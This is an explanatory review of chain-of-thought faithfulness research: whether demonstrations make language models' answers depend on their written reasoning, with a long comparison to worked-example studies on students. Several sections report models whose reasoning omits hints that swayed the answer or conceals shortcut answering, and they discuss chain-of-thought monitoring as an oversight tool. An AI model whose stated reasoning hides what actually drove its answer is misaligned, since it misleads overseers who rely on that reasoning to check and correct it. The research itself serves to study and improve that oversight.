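# Whether demonstrations make language models use their written reasoning

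## What it means for a model to use its reasoning

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, a sampling rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. If the text so far is a question, the continuation may be a bare answer or several sentences of reasoning followed by an answer. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large models readily write one when the prompt includes a few demonstrations, which are solved problems with the question, reasoning and answer written out. With eight demonstrations in the prompt, PaLM 540B, a Google model, solved 57% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school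 word problems, compared with 18% when the examples gave only questions and answers. Prompting with a few demonstrations is called few-shot, and prompting with none is called zero-shot.

A model's answer may not come from the reasoning written before it, though readers naturally assume it does. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the order in which a model produces its text implies nothing about cause. A model may settle on an answer from the question alone and still write out tidy working before stating it. The questions are whether showing a model worked solutions makes its answers depend on the working it writes, and whether it makes that working easier to read.

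One problem serves as the example throughout. A bakery sells 36 muffins in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. How many does it sell in all? The model writes that half of 36 is 18 and that 36 + 18 = 54, and answers 54. Suppose someone changes the 18 to 20 and lets the model continue from there. If the model then answers 56, the written step determined the answer. Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) calls such reasoning load-bearing. If the model still answers 54, the number came from somewhere else, most likely the question, which is still in the model's context.

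### Two paths to the answer

Almost all current language models are transformers. When a transformer computes a token, it can use a mechanism called attention to draw on the internal states at every earlier position. When the model starts its answer, those positions hold the question, any demonstrations and the reasoning, and the architecture does not give the reasoning priority.

Write P for the prompt (the question with its instructions), D for the demonstrations, C for the reasoning and A for the answer. Then

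p(C, A | P, D) = p(C | P, D) × p(A | P, C, D)

This is the chain rule of probability and assumes nothing about the model. The factor p(C | P, D) describes how the model writes the reasoning, and p(A | P, C, D) describes how it then chooses an answer. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, start from the same split without a separate D. They define a faithful process as one in which the answer factor reduces to p(A | C), so the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. An ordinary model can violate this because its answer can also depend directly on P. A bypass occurs when the model reaches the answer from the prompt without relying on the written reasoning. Blocking the answer's attention to the prompt does not remove every other path. Wang and colleagues note that the internal states at the reasoning tokens were computed with access to the prompt, so they can carry information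 about the question that does not appear in the written reasoning.

How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, and how much on the instruction, varies from task to task. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, a long-outdated OpenAI model, by changing either the reasoning or the instruction and keeping the other fixed. On GSM8K, randomly changing the numbers in the reasoning cut accuracy from 74% to 2%, while suggesting a wrong answer in the instruction made no difference. On the addition of long numbers, scrambling the reasoning lowered accuracy only from 78% to 76%, but the wrong suggestion cut it to 23%. This suggests that the model made little use of the digit-by-digit working it wrote for these sums.

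D appears in both factors. Through p(C | P, D), a demonstration changes what the model writes. After several bakery problems solved one operation at a time, the model will probably solve the muffin problem the same way. Through p(A | P, C, D), a demonstration can change how the model gets from its written reasoning to the answer, for instance by showing that the final line repeats the last number computed. But it can also influence the answer independently of the reasoning. Suppose the muffin problem is multiple choice, and the right option in every demonstration has a black square beside it. The model can then pick whichever option has the square. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) used this trick, with the square beside a wrong option in the final question. In another of its prompts, one demonstration was the final question itself,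 with a wrong answer. Neither trick is possible in a zero-shot prompt, so demonstrations meant to make a model rely on its reasoning can give it new ways to answer without it.

This also complicates the strict definition of a faithful process. A demonstration that teaches the model to copy its last computed number into the answer makes A depend on D even when C is fixed. That is a departure from p(A | C), yet it strengthens the desired dependence of A on C. It is better to compare how far the answer moves when C changes with how far it moves when P or D changes and C stays fixed. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) made this kind of comparison for GPT-3.5-Turbo and found that demonstrations slightly weakened the effect of the instruction on the answer and strengthened that of the reasoning.

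### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

"The answer depends on the reasoning" can still mean several things. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes three such claims because its experiments on training needed measures.

Reasoning is *sufficient* if it determines the answer:

H(A | C) is low

H is entropy, the uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows C. It is zero when C leaves only one possible answer.

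Reasoning is *complete* if, given the reasoning, the prompt adds nothing about the answer:

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C) ≈ 0

I is conditional mutual information, which here measures how much seeing P as well as C reduces uncertainty about A. When there are demonstrations, D, the condition has to become I(P, D; A | C) ≈ 0, because otherwise it would not detect the effect of the black squares.

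Reasoning is *necessary* if changing it changes the answer:

p(A | P, D, do(C = c′)) ≠ p(A | P, D, do(C = c))

The "do" comes from causal inference and means that an experimenter has set the reasoning to c′ instead of letting the model write it. In the muffin problem, c is the working with 18 and c′ is the working with 20. Necessity then means that replacing c with c′ moves probability from 54 towards 56.

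Variations on the muffin problem show how each property can hold without the others.

| What happens | Sufficient | Complete | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The working arrives at 54, but the model answers 72 whenever a note in the prompt gives 72 as the answer | yes | no | no |
| The model writes "let me think about this" and picks a number at random, whatever the question | no | yes | no |
| The model writes only "18 in the afternoon" and takes the 36 from the question | no | no | yes |
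| The model writes correct working, but gets 54 from the question alone | yes | yes | no |

The row with the note looks odd because the reasoning points to one number and the model gives another. If one computes both quantities from the model's own behaviour, this case cannot occur in pure form, because I(P; A | C) never exceeds H(A | C). When the reasoning leaves no uncertainty about the answer, the prompt can add no information. Jia and colleagues, however, compute the entropy with a second model that sees only the reasoning. Reasoning is sufficient in their sense if it would leave a reader sure of one answer, even if the first model gives a different one.

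The bottom row makes the subject hard because every transcript from such a model looks perfect. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct solutions by LaMDA 137B, another Google model, and found the reasoning sound in all but two. A model could produce that result whether it used its reasoning or ignored it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes the general point that an answer may agree with the model's own intermediate result and still have come from a shortcut. Only an intervention can show whether the model used its reasoning. Wei and colleagues had some evidence from an intervention. When their demonstrations put the reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning at all. Putting the reasoning first therefore helped on average, but an average doesn't show on which problems the model used it.

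### Four tests

Most experiments rely on one of four interventions. The simplest is to cut the reasoning short. Lanham and colleagues truncated it after each sentence in turn, asked for the answer each time, and counted how often this matched the answer given after the full text. A related test replaces the whole text with dots. If the model answers 54 before writing any working, it did not need the working. It may still use it, just as a person who can halve 36 in her head may still read the 18 off the page. An early 54 is therefore good evidence that the model does not need its working, but weaker evidence that it does not use it.

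Inserting a mistake is a closer test of whether a model uses its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues had another model rewrite one sentence to contain an error, removed everything after it, and let the original model continue. Jia and Mu sort the results into three outcomes. If 20 replaces 18, the model may continue to 56, which is error propagation. It may write something like "wait, half of 36 is 18" and answer 54, which is self-correction. Or it may reach 54 as though the 20 were not there, which is a silent bypass. Self-correction and silent bypass are hard to tell apart. Jia and Mu had an AI judge label 15,336 continuations that did not propagate the error, and the share it labelled silent bypass ranged from 4% to 89% across four wordings of the instructions. The count of propagated errors, which is based on wrong final answers, did not change.

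Jia and Mu take any recovery of the right answer as a sign that the written reasoning did not determine it. This inference is too strong for self-correction. A model that writes a new sentence, "half of 36 is 18", may well take its answer from that sentence, even though the inserted step did not affect the answer.

An answer of 56 should also be interpreted with some caution. The model can reread the edited number, and rereading an altered transcript may differ from the way the model's own steps normally lead to the answer. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared editing the text with changing the model's internal states at the same step, using artificial lookup puzzles for which they knew what the altered answer should be. Editing the text moved Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to that answer in 88% of cases, while changing the internal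 states did so in 77%. Text edits are easier to run, but they probably give an upper estimate of how much a step affects the answer.

The hint test alters the prompt rather than the reasoning. An experimenter adds a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is 72", selects the cases in which the model switches to 72, and checks whether the reasoning mentions the professor. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reproduced the usual result on three small models. In at least 80% of the switches, the reasoning did not mention the hint, though this figure is rough because the AI judge that looked for mentions caught only 31% of them. They then asked whether the hint still affected the answer through reasoning that didn't mention it. For example, in a problem about a bakery, the hint could lead the model to write that the bakery sold 36 muffins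 in the afternoon as well, so 36 + 36 = 72. The answer would then depend on the written reasoning even though the reasoning doesn't mention the professor.

To measure this, Zaman and Srivastava recombined prompts and reasoning from runs with and without the hint:

direct effect = p(72 | hinted prompt, original C) − p(72 | original prompt, original C)

indirect effect = p(72 | original prompt, C written under the hint) − p(72 | original prompt, original C)

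*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) had already treated reasoning as a mediator in this way. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect differed from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. With black squares planted in the demonstrations, the indirect effect was generally larger than the direct effect. A cue in D can therefore affect the answer by changing the reasoning.

Researchers change a fact in the question in two ways. The first keeps the old reasoning in place, so the question might now give 40 muffins while the working still reads 36 + 18 = 54. An answer of 60 must then come from the question, and Wang and colleagues count such changed answers as signs of a shortcut. The second has the model start again on the changed question and compares the two runs. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, ask whether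 a second model that has seen the original reasoning can predict the new answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to images by removing one object and checking whether the model's explanation mentions that object when the answer changes.

### Load-bearing, disclosure and legibility

Studies use the word "faithfulness" for the results of all these tests, but it covers at least two different findings. Cutting the reasoning or inserting mistakes into it tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning. The usual hint test checks whether the reasoning mentions the things in the prompt that influenced the answer.

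A model's reasoning can affect its answer without disclosing what influenced that answer. Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that had failed to mention a hint and replaced it with dots, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one. Text can also disclose an influence without affecting the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* compared reasoning written before the answer with explanations written after it. The later explanations tracked the influence of the missing object more closely, although text written after an answer cannot have caused it.

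A result from Jia and colleagues may also be relevant. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54%. Yet cutting off the answer's access to the reasoning changed Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's. Jia and colleagues treat this as a flaw in that test of whether the reasoning is necessary, and a second measure, based on gradients, ranked the models as they expected. But they used disclosure to judge a measure of causal dependence, and a model that acknowledges hints more often need not depend more on its reasoning.

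Legibility is how well a reader, human or model, can follow and check the reasoning. Assessing it doesn't require intervening on the model. The muffin working is equally legible whether or not the model used it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a capable model to score legibility separately from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Text that reads well may still be hard to check. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of AI models some computer code, another model's security analysis of it and the reference answer. The jury's verdict matched the human one in 42% of cases, whereas calling every analysis correct would have matched it in 53%.

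These distinctions matter because people, and increasingly other AI systems, read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour that the final output may not reveal. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. An overseer looking for the influence of a planted cue needs the reasoning to disclose it. An overseer who corrects a wrong step and expects a corrected answer needs the answer to depend on the reasoning. Both need text they can follow.

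### Two ways of showing a model solutions

Demonstrations go into the prompt and leave the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces trains the model further on recorded chains of thought, adjusting its weights, the numbers that govern its behaviour, until it imitates those traces. This is called distillation when the traces come from another model, usually a stronger one. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Its developers had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to make it write long reasoning before it answers. The fine-tuned Qwen model learned to reflect and backtrack. Wei and colleagues had recommended prompting partly because large sets of good written solutions are expensive to produce, while a prompt needs only a handful.

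In the factorisation, fine-tuning removes D and changes both factors through the weights. The usual training objective is to make this sum small:

−log p(C | P) − log p(A | P, C)

The answer term rewards a high probability for 54 however the model gets there. In a correct solution to the muffin problem, 54 follows from both the question and the written working, so the example doesn't favor a model that uses the working over one that ignores it. The same is true when the solution appears in the prompt as a demonstration. Wang and colleagues remove this ambiguity from their training data by pairing one question with two lines of reasoning that lead to different answers. A model that ignores the reasoning cannot get both right. Ordinary demonstrations and ordinary traces contain no such pairs. If they make a model use its reasoning, they must do so less directly, by changing what the model writes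 or by teaching it to read the answer off the last line.

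## Experiments on students: worked examples and self-explanation

Since the 1980s, psychologists have run experiments on what students learn from solved problems, which they call worked examples. A worked example has the same parts as a demonstration. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) reproduces one in which a ballot box holds three red balls and two white ones, and someone draws two balls without putting the first one back. The solution gives the chance of drawing a red ball as 3/5 and the chance of then drawing a white one as 2/4, and multiplies them to get 3/10. It does not explain why they should be multiplied. Much of the research compares how well students do afterwards when they copy such a step and when they work out the reason for it.

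### Studying solutions instead of solving problems

In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985), John Sweller and Graham Cooper tested whether students could learn algebra by studying solved problems. Many educators had believed that students learned to solve problems by solving a lot of them. One of the paper's five experiments compared Year 9, Year 11 and university students, and found that the more experienced students were better at remembering equations and at telling apart equations that look alike but need different solutions. In the other four, some students studied solved algebra problems while others spent the same amount of time solving such problems themselves. On a later test, the students who had studied examples solved similar problems in about half the time and made a fifth as many errors, according to reading notes by the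 researcher Andy Matuschak. The advantage did not extend to problems that differed even modestly from the ones they had studied.

Later classroom results were more encouraging on that point. *Student Learning* (Lee and Anderson, 2013) describes an experiment by Carroll (1994) in which high-school students learned to turn phrases such as "five less than a number" into expressions such as x − 5. One group received 12 solved examples, each followed by a problem to solve, while the other group solved all 24 as problems. The example group made fewer errors on immediate and delayed tests, including on new kinds of problem. They also needed less help from the teacher and finished sooner.

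Sweller's explanation is cognitive load. Human working memory can hold only a few things at once. A beginner who has to solve 5x − 3 = 12 compares the equation with the goal, looks for an operation that narrows the difference, and keeps track of what she has already tried. This search takes up most of her working memory and leaves little for noticing a pattern (a schema) that would help with other equations. A worked example removes the search. Sweller and his colleagues later distinguished between the load inherent in the material, the extraneous load caused by poor teaching materials, and the useful effort of building a schema.

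Some evidence supports this account. Tuovinen and Sweller (1999) taught college students to use a database program, either with worked examples or by letting them explore. Students who explored learned less and reported more mental effort, but only if they had little experience with such programs. The effort ratings are self-reported, so they are weaker evidence than the test scores. Badly laid-out examples also fail in the way the theory predicts. As Atkinson and colleagues recount, Tarmizi and Sweller (1988) gave students solved geometry problems with the text printed apart from the diagram. They did no better than students who solved the problems themselves, and were slower on the later test. Moving the text into the diagram restored the benefit.

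Koedinger and colleagues (2010) explain the effect differently. They argue that beginners who only practise have too little information to infer the procedure, and that examples supply what is missing. The two explanations have the same implications for most students but different ones for a language model, which has no obvious equivalent of a person's limited working memory.

### What good students do with an example

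Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) studied why students learn such different amounts from the same examples. They recorded eight college students learning mechanics from a physics textbook. The students read the chapter, talked aloud while studying three worked examples, and then solved problems with the book open. The researchers compared the four who solved the most problems, averaging 82% correct, with the four who solved the fewest, averaging 46%. The good solvers had explained more to themselves while studying, a pattern known as the self-explanation effect. They had produced 15.3 explanations per example, compared with 2.8 for the poor solvers, according to *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994).

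*A Model of the Self-Explanation Effect* (VanLehn, Jones and Chi, 1992) summarises other differences between the groups in the recordings. When the poor solvers commented on their own understanding, 85% of their comments said that they understood, though their later scores showed that they often had not. The good solvers' comments were split almost evenly between "that makes sense" and "how did they get that?" Both groups went back to the examples on most problems. The good solvers did so 2.7 times per problem and read 1.6 lines each time. The poor solvers did so 6.7 times per problem and read 13 lines each time, often starting from the top.

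Comparing eight students sorted by their results cannot show that explaining causes learning. The good solvers might have known more physics to begin with. VanLehn and colleagues argue against this because both groups averaged 5.5 out of 12 on a test of Newton's laws taken just before the examples. By the end, the good solvers had reached 8.5 and the poor solvers 5.75. Lee and Anderson point out that the good solvers also spent longer on the examples. Renkl (1997) held study time constant to remove this difference. In his study, the students who did best either related each step to a principle or tried to predict the next step before looking at it.

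In 1994, Chi and colleagues directly tested whether explaining a text causes students to learn more from it. They gave 24 eighth-graders a 101-sentence passage about the circulatory system, asking 14 to explain each sentence after reading it and the other 10 to read the passage twice. The prompted students gained 32 percentage points from the first test to the last, and the others gained 22. On the hardest questions, which required inferences that the passage did not spell out, the prompted students gained 22.6 points and the others gained 12.5.

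This experiment is better evidence of cause than the earlier one, but a serious weakness is that the prompted students spent an average of 2 hours 5 minutes on the passage, while the others spent 1 hour 6 minutes. At 22 places the experimenter also asked the prompted students what a part of the system was for, which may have pointed them to what mattered. The students were also reading a text, not studying solved problems.

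Chi and colleagues counted a remark as a self-explanation only if it went beyond the text. One student read that the septum divides the heart and that each side pumps blood to a different place, and concluded that the septum is like a wall and keeps the blood from mixing. That counted, but replacing "transport" with "carry" did not. Hausmann and VanLehn (2007) used worked examples to test whether this distinction matters. Students prompted to explain the steps learned more than students asked to paraphrase explanations already provided.

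### Cascade: how explaining could lead to learning

VanLehn and colleagues built a computer program, Cascade, to specify what explaining an example involves. It worked on the same physics examples and problems as the 1989 students. The researchers had estimated that a student needed 62 physics rules to solve the problems, and that the textbook chapter stated only 29 of them. Cascade had to learn the rest, starting from those 29, some common-sense physics, and some very general rules, such as the rule that a part often has the same properties as the whole.

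To simulate a good student, Cascade derives each line of an example in these steps:

1. It looks for a known rule that matches the line, and tries to show that every quantity in the line has the value given there.
2. If it succeeds, it stores what the line was meant to find and which rule found it.
3. If it gets stuck, it backs up and looks for another derivation. If there is none, a rule is missing.
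4. It tries the very general rules at the gap. When one of them fills it, the program makes a narrower version that fits this kind of case, and keeps it if the whole line then follows.
5. If nothing fills the gap, it accepts the line and stores an instruction to do the same in similar problems.

The program needed that last step for an example with three strings tied in a knot. The textbook solution treats the knot as the object on which the forces act. None of the eight students, including the good ones, could explain why, and when they met similar problems later they went back to the example and copied its choice of the knot.

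When Cascade solves a new problem, it finds a similar example, looks up the goal it had at the corresponding point, and tries the rule that worked there. If it has no suitable rule and cannot form one, it finds a line in the example that mentions the right kind of quantity, substitutes the new names and numbers, and uses the line as if it were a law of physics. VanLehn and colleagues saw the poor solvers do this. Cascade simulates a poor student by skipping the derivations, which leaves it with only the printed lines.

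A short equation shows the difference. Suppose a student has this example:

5x − 3 = 12

5x = 15

x = 3

The new problem is 4x + 6 = 14. A student who copies matches 5 with 4, 3 with 6, and 12 with 14. In the example, 15 came from adding 3 to 12, so he adds 6 to 14, writes 4x = 20 and answers x = 5. This is wrong, since 4 × 5 + 6 = 26. If the problem had been 4x − 6 = 14, the same copying would have given the right answer, also 5. A test with only subtraction problems like this one would not reveal that he had not understood the example.

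A student who explains the example asks how 5x = 15 follows from the line above. She has no rule for removing the −3, but she knows that two equal amounts stay equal if the same thing happens to both. She sees that adding 3 to each side leaves 5x on the left and 15 on the right, so she forms a rule: to remove a number that is subtracted from one side, add it to both. She also remembers that the purpose of the step was to leave the x term by itself. She has the same purpose in the new problem, but she gets stuck again because the 6 is added and her rule does not fit. Using the same general idea, she subtracts 6 from both sides, which gives 4x = 8 and x = 2. She has learned a second rule while solving the problem.

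VanLehn and colleagues ran Cascade four times on 23 problems, switching parts of it off.

| What the simulated student does | Correct rules learned from examples | Correct rules learned while solving | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the examples, reuses the stored derivations, and copies lines when stuck | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| Explains the examples and copies lines, but does not reuse the derivations | 8 | 6 | 21 |
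| Explains the examples, but neither reuses the derivations nor copies lines | 8 | 6 | 19 |
| Does not explain the examples, and copies lines when stuck | 0 | 3 | 9 |

Explaining the examples more than doubled the number of problems solved. Most of the benefit came during problem solving, when the simulated good student learned 15 rules and the poor student learned only three. The poor student got stuck more often, but usually after a mistake, when any new rule was likely to be wrong too. The two middle rows show that copying led to two more solved problems but no additional correct rules.

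The program shows that these mechanisms are enough to produce the pattern in the 1989 recordings, but not that students use them. VanLehn and colleagues designed it to reproduce that pattern, and they say they based many of their claims about what students did on their memory of about 3,000 pages of transcripts. Still, *The Content of Self-Explanations*, an analysis of what the 1989 students said, fits the account. Some of the students' explanations applied a principle from the chapter to a particular line of an example. Others generalised from the line itself, adding knowledge the student had lacked.

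### When examples stop helping

Worked examples help beginners most. Kalyuga and colleagues (2001), whose study Lee and Anderson describe, taught trade apprentices to write programs for controlling electrical relays. Apprentices who were given worked examples did better early in the training than those who only solved problems, but did worse by the end. Researchers call this expertise reversal. The cognitive load explanation is that experienced learners already have a schema and must spend effort reconciling it with guidance they do not need. Koedinger's explanation is that they already know the information in the examples and need practice to become fluent.

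A meta-analysis of this reversal by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod covers 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an article for teachers. The reversal may not occur in every kind of task. Nievelstein and colleagues (2013) found that worked examples of legal cases helped both beginners and advanced law students. This might be because legal cases have no fixed procedure that a student can finish learning.

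Atkinson and colleagues adopt a theory of skill from Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) that helps explain why the benefit fades. A learner begins by solving problems by analogy with examples, then forms rules that she can put into words. With practice she performs the procedure quickly without consulting the rules, and eventually she can recall many answers directly. These stages overlap, so she may recall the answer to a familiar problem and need the rules for the next one. Examples are most useful while she is still working by analogy or beginning to form rules.

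Teachers can adjust to this by fading the examples. Students begin with a complete solution, then receive solutions with one or more steps missing, and finally solve whole problems. Renkl and colleagues (2002) found that fading improved performance on similar problems compared with the usual pairs of examples and problems. Salden and colleagues (2010) used geometry tutoring software that estimated how well each student had mastered each theorem and removed steps accordingly. On delayed tests, these students did better than students whose steps were removed on a fixed schedule and students who solved problems with the tutor throughout.

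### Varied examples

The evidence is mixed on whether varied examples help students learn more than one pattern of solution. Paas and van Merriënboer (1994) found that variety helped only when the lesson kept extraneous load low, as worked examples can. Quilici and Mayer found that three examples of each type of problem were no better than one for teaching students to sort new problems by type.

Rittle-Johnson and Star (2007) varied the solution instead of the problem. Seventh-graders studied two ways of solving the same equation, such as 3(x + 1) = 15. Some saw the solutions side by side and compared them, while others saw them on separate pages. Students who compared them became better at carrying out procedures and choosing an efficient one, but they understood the concepts no better than the others. In a follow-up with eighth-graders in 2009, comparing two methods for one problem worked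 better than comparing two problems solved by one method.

Prior knowledge mattered here too, but in the opposite direction from expertise reversal. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues (2009) found that comparing methods helped students who had tried algebra on the first test and harmed those who had not. A student who knows neither method has two unfamiliar solutions to follow, so variety seems to help only once a student can follow each example on its own.

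### What the pooled studies show

Christina Barbieri's team at the University of Delaware combined the results of studies on worked examples in mathematics in a meta-analysis. The university reports that the team screened 8,033 abstracts and kept 43 articles, 41 of them experimental. These contained 55 studies, and worked examples raised scores by an average of 0.48 standard deviations. Meta-analyses express the difference between two groups in this unit, which measures how widely individual scores spread. The team included unpublished work to limit publication bias, which arises when studies that find no effect go unpublished.

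Learning and the Brain notes the surprising result that adding prompts for self-explanation reduced the benefit of worked examples. This result comes from comparing studies that used prompts with studies that did not, and the two sets may have differed in other ways. Experiments that assign some students to explain and others not to are better evidence, and on the whole they favour explaining. Across 64 studies with 5,917 participants, covering many subjects, students induced to explain scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the rest. Explaining also had a detectable benefit in the experiments that used worked examples.

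The average of 0.55 may be too high. It was 0.72 in studies where the explaining group had more time and 0.41 where the times were equal, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. Most studies did not report the times. Publication bias is also hard to rule out. It would take 274 missing studies with no effect to pull the average below 0.1, so the whole effect is unlikely to be an artefact. But this calculation does not estimate how much smaller the true effect might be, and it assumes that the missing studies average zero, when some may have found harm.

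Self-explanation also fails under some conditions. In mathematics, prompts to self-explain produce small to moderate gains on tests given right after the lesson, but there is much less evidence that the gains last or that they occur in ordinary classrooms. The gains are larger when students have help in producing good explanations. Aleven and Koedinger (2002) did find a benefit in geometry classes, where students typed the principle behind each step and software told them whether it was right. McEldoon and colleagues (2013) had one group of elementary-school pupils explain while another spent the same time on extra problems, and the two groups did about equally well. Prompts that ask students about their planning or performance, instead of the material, have shown no reliable benefit. *Eliciting explanations* (2016) cites a growing number of studies in which prompting improved some aspects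 of learning and worsened others.

In the 64 studies, students who explained the material themselves outperformed those who received an explanation by 0.35 standard deviations. The evidence for this advantage is weaker for worked examples. Lee and Anderson describe a meta-analysis by Wittwer and Renkl (2010) of 21 experiments, in which adding a written explanation to examples raised scores by only 0.16 standard deviations. Prompting students to explain the examples themselves worked about as well. In one experiment, by Lovett (1992), students who studied worked examples did better on unfamiliar problems when they received explanations than when they produced their own. But Schworm and Renkl (2006) found that supplied explanations hurt students who were already explaining the examples to themselves, apparently because those students then explained less.

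### Five predictions for language models

If models respond to solved problems as students do, five things should follow.

1. Demonstrations should help a model that lacks a procedure, and do little or do harm where it already has one. A model that reliably solves the muffin problem with no demonstrations should gain nothing from eight other bakery problems. Researchers can test this by adding and removing demonstrations across tasks of different difficulty and models of different ability.

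2. A model should copy the surface of demonstrations that do not explain their steps. If every demonstration ends by adding two numbers, the model may add them even when the question asks how many more muffins the bakery sold in the morning. Experiments that put wrong or irrelevant steps into the demonstrations can reveal such copying.

3. Explanations that a model produces itself should help more than explanations that someone supplies. The student evidence for this is the weakest of the five, since the advantage is small in general and uncertain for worked examples. The test is to compare demonstrations that the model has explained with the same demonstrations explained by a person or another model.

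4. Varied demonstrations should work better than similar ones, provided the model can follow each of them. Researchers can vary the problems, the methods or both while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed.

5. Written steps should matter less to the answer as skill grows. A larger or better-trained model may not need the 18 in the muffin problem at all. Cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, on easy and hard problems, tests this directly.

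The second and fifth predictions bear most closely on whether reasoning is load-bearing. The others mainly concern whether the model gets more answers right.

### Where the comparison breaks

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so the model loses the demonstrations in one prompt by the next, whereas a student can put an example away and still know something new the next day. Prompting is closer to solving problems with the textbook open, as the 1989 students did. Fine-tuning looks more like studying because its effects last. But its usual objective rewards a model for reproducing the solution, without requiring it to derive the lines or find out which rule is missing. A model might still learn such rules if they help it predict the text, but that has to be tested.

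A model also writes its chain of thought while solving a problem, whereas students in the physics study explained the reasons for steps in someone else's solution before solving problems of their own. A chain of thought is closer to what psychologists call thinking aloud, in which a person reports whatever passes through her mind as she works. Chi has argued that thinking aloud differs from self-explanation because it involves no particular effort to understand. The nearest counterpart to self-explanation would be a model that comments on each step of a demonstration before it starts the new question.

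It is also doubtful that the concept of cognitive load applies to language models. A transformer's attention gives it access to the whole prompt, so a long example does not overload its memory as it would a student's. Long or confusing prompts may still impair a model's performance, but not necessarily for the same reason. The idea that examples supply missing information applies more easily to models.

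Psychologists counted students' explanations and then scored their answers to later problems. The largest gap is that they did not change a line of a student's working halfway through to see whether the answer changed too. So if a model scored better after demonstrations, that would match the student results, but it would not show that the model had used its written reasoning.

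## Experiments that alter the demonstrations in a prompt

Researchers can find out which parts of a demonstration's solution matter by changing one line and testing the same model on the same questions again. Since 2022, they have put wrong answers and invalid steps into demonstrations, replaced the numbers with Greek letters, and scrambled the words. Nearly all of these experiments measure accuracy, so they are better evidence of what a model takes from demonstrations than of whether its answer depends on the reasoning it then writes.

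### Early experiments on reasoning and labels

Wei and colleagues found that adding reasoning to the demonstrations raised accuracy, then tested which part of the added text was responsible. LaMDA 137B solved 6.5% of GSM8K when the demonstrations gave only answers and 14.3% when they included reasoning. It solved 5.4% with just an equation before each answer, and 6.4% with a row of dots as long as the equation. So the gain came neither from the extra tokens nor from the equation alone. The writer's style made less difference. When two colleagues wrote their own solutions to the same problems, the model solved 15.5% and 17.6%.

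Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, studied demonstrations with no reasoning, such as a film review followed by the label "positive". They gave six language models 16 demonstrations each and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, this lowered performance by at most about 5 points, and by 2.6 points on average in classification. Even demonstrations with only wrong labels were much better than none.

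Other changes did more harm. Replacing the reviews with unrelated text usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Demonstrations that listed only inputs or only labels were about as useful as no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mostly show a model what kind of input and label to expect and how to lay them out. The model has already learned to associate praise with "positive" in earlier training.

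Later work has narrowed this conclusion. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that reversing the labels substantially lowered classification performance, and that the effect varied with the task and the set-up. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) found that larger models can follow the prompt even when it contradicts what they already associate with a label. The original study also found some large effects that don't show in its averages. On one financial news dataset, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

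### Demonstrations with invalid steps

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) asked whether the steps in a demonstration have to be valid. In one of their demonstrations, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. To find how many are left, a valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. In the invalid version, the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39. The 6 is neither given in the problem nor derived from it, but the final answer is still right.

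The researchers rewrote all eight demonstrations in this way and tested text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, on 800 GSM8K problems. It solved 15.4% when the demonstrations gave only answers, 48.5% with valid reasoning and 39.5% with invalid reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe this as keeping over 80% of the performance, which is 39.5 as a share of 48.5. But the model could solve some problems without any reasoning in the demonstrations, so it is more informative to ask how much of the gain remained:

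(39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4) ≈ 0.73

Invalid steps therefore preserved nearly three-quarters of the gain, which is still surprising.

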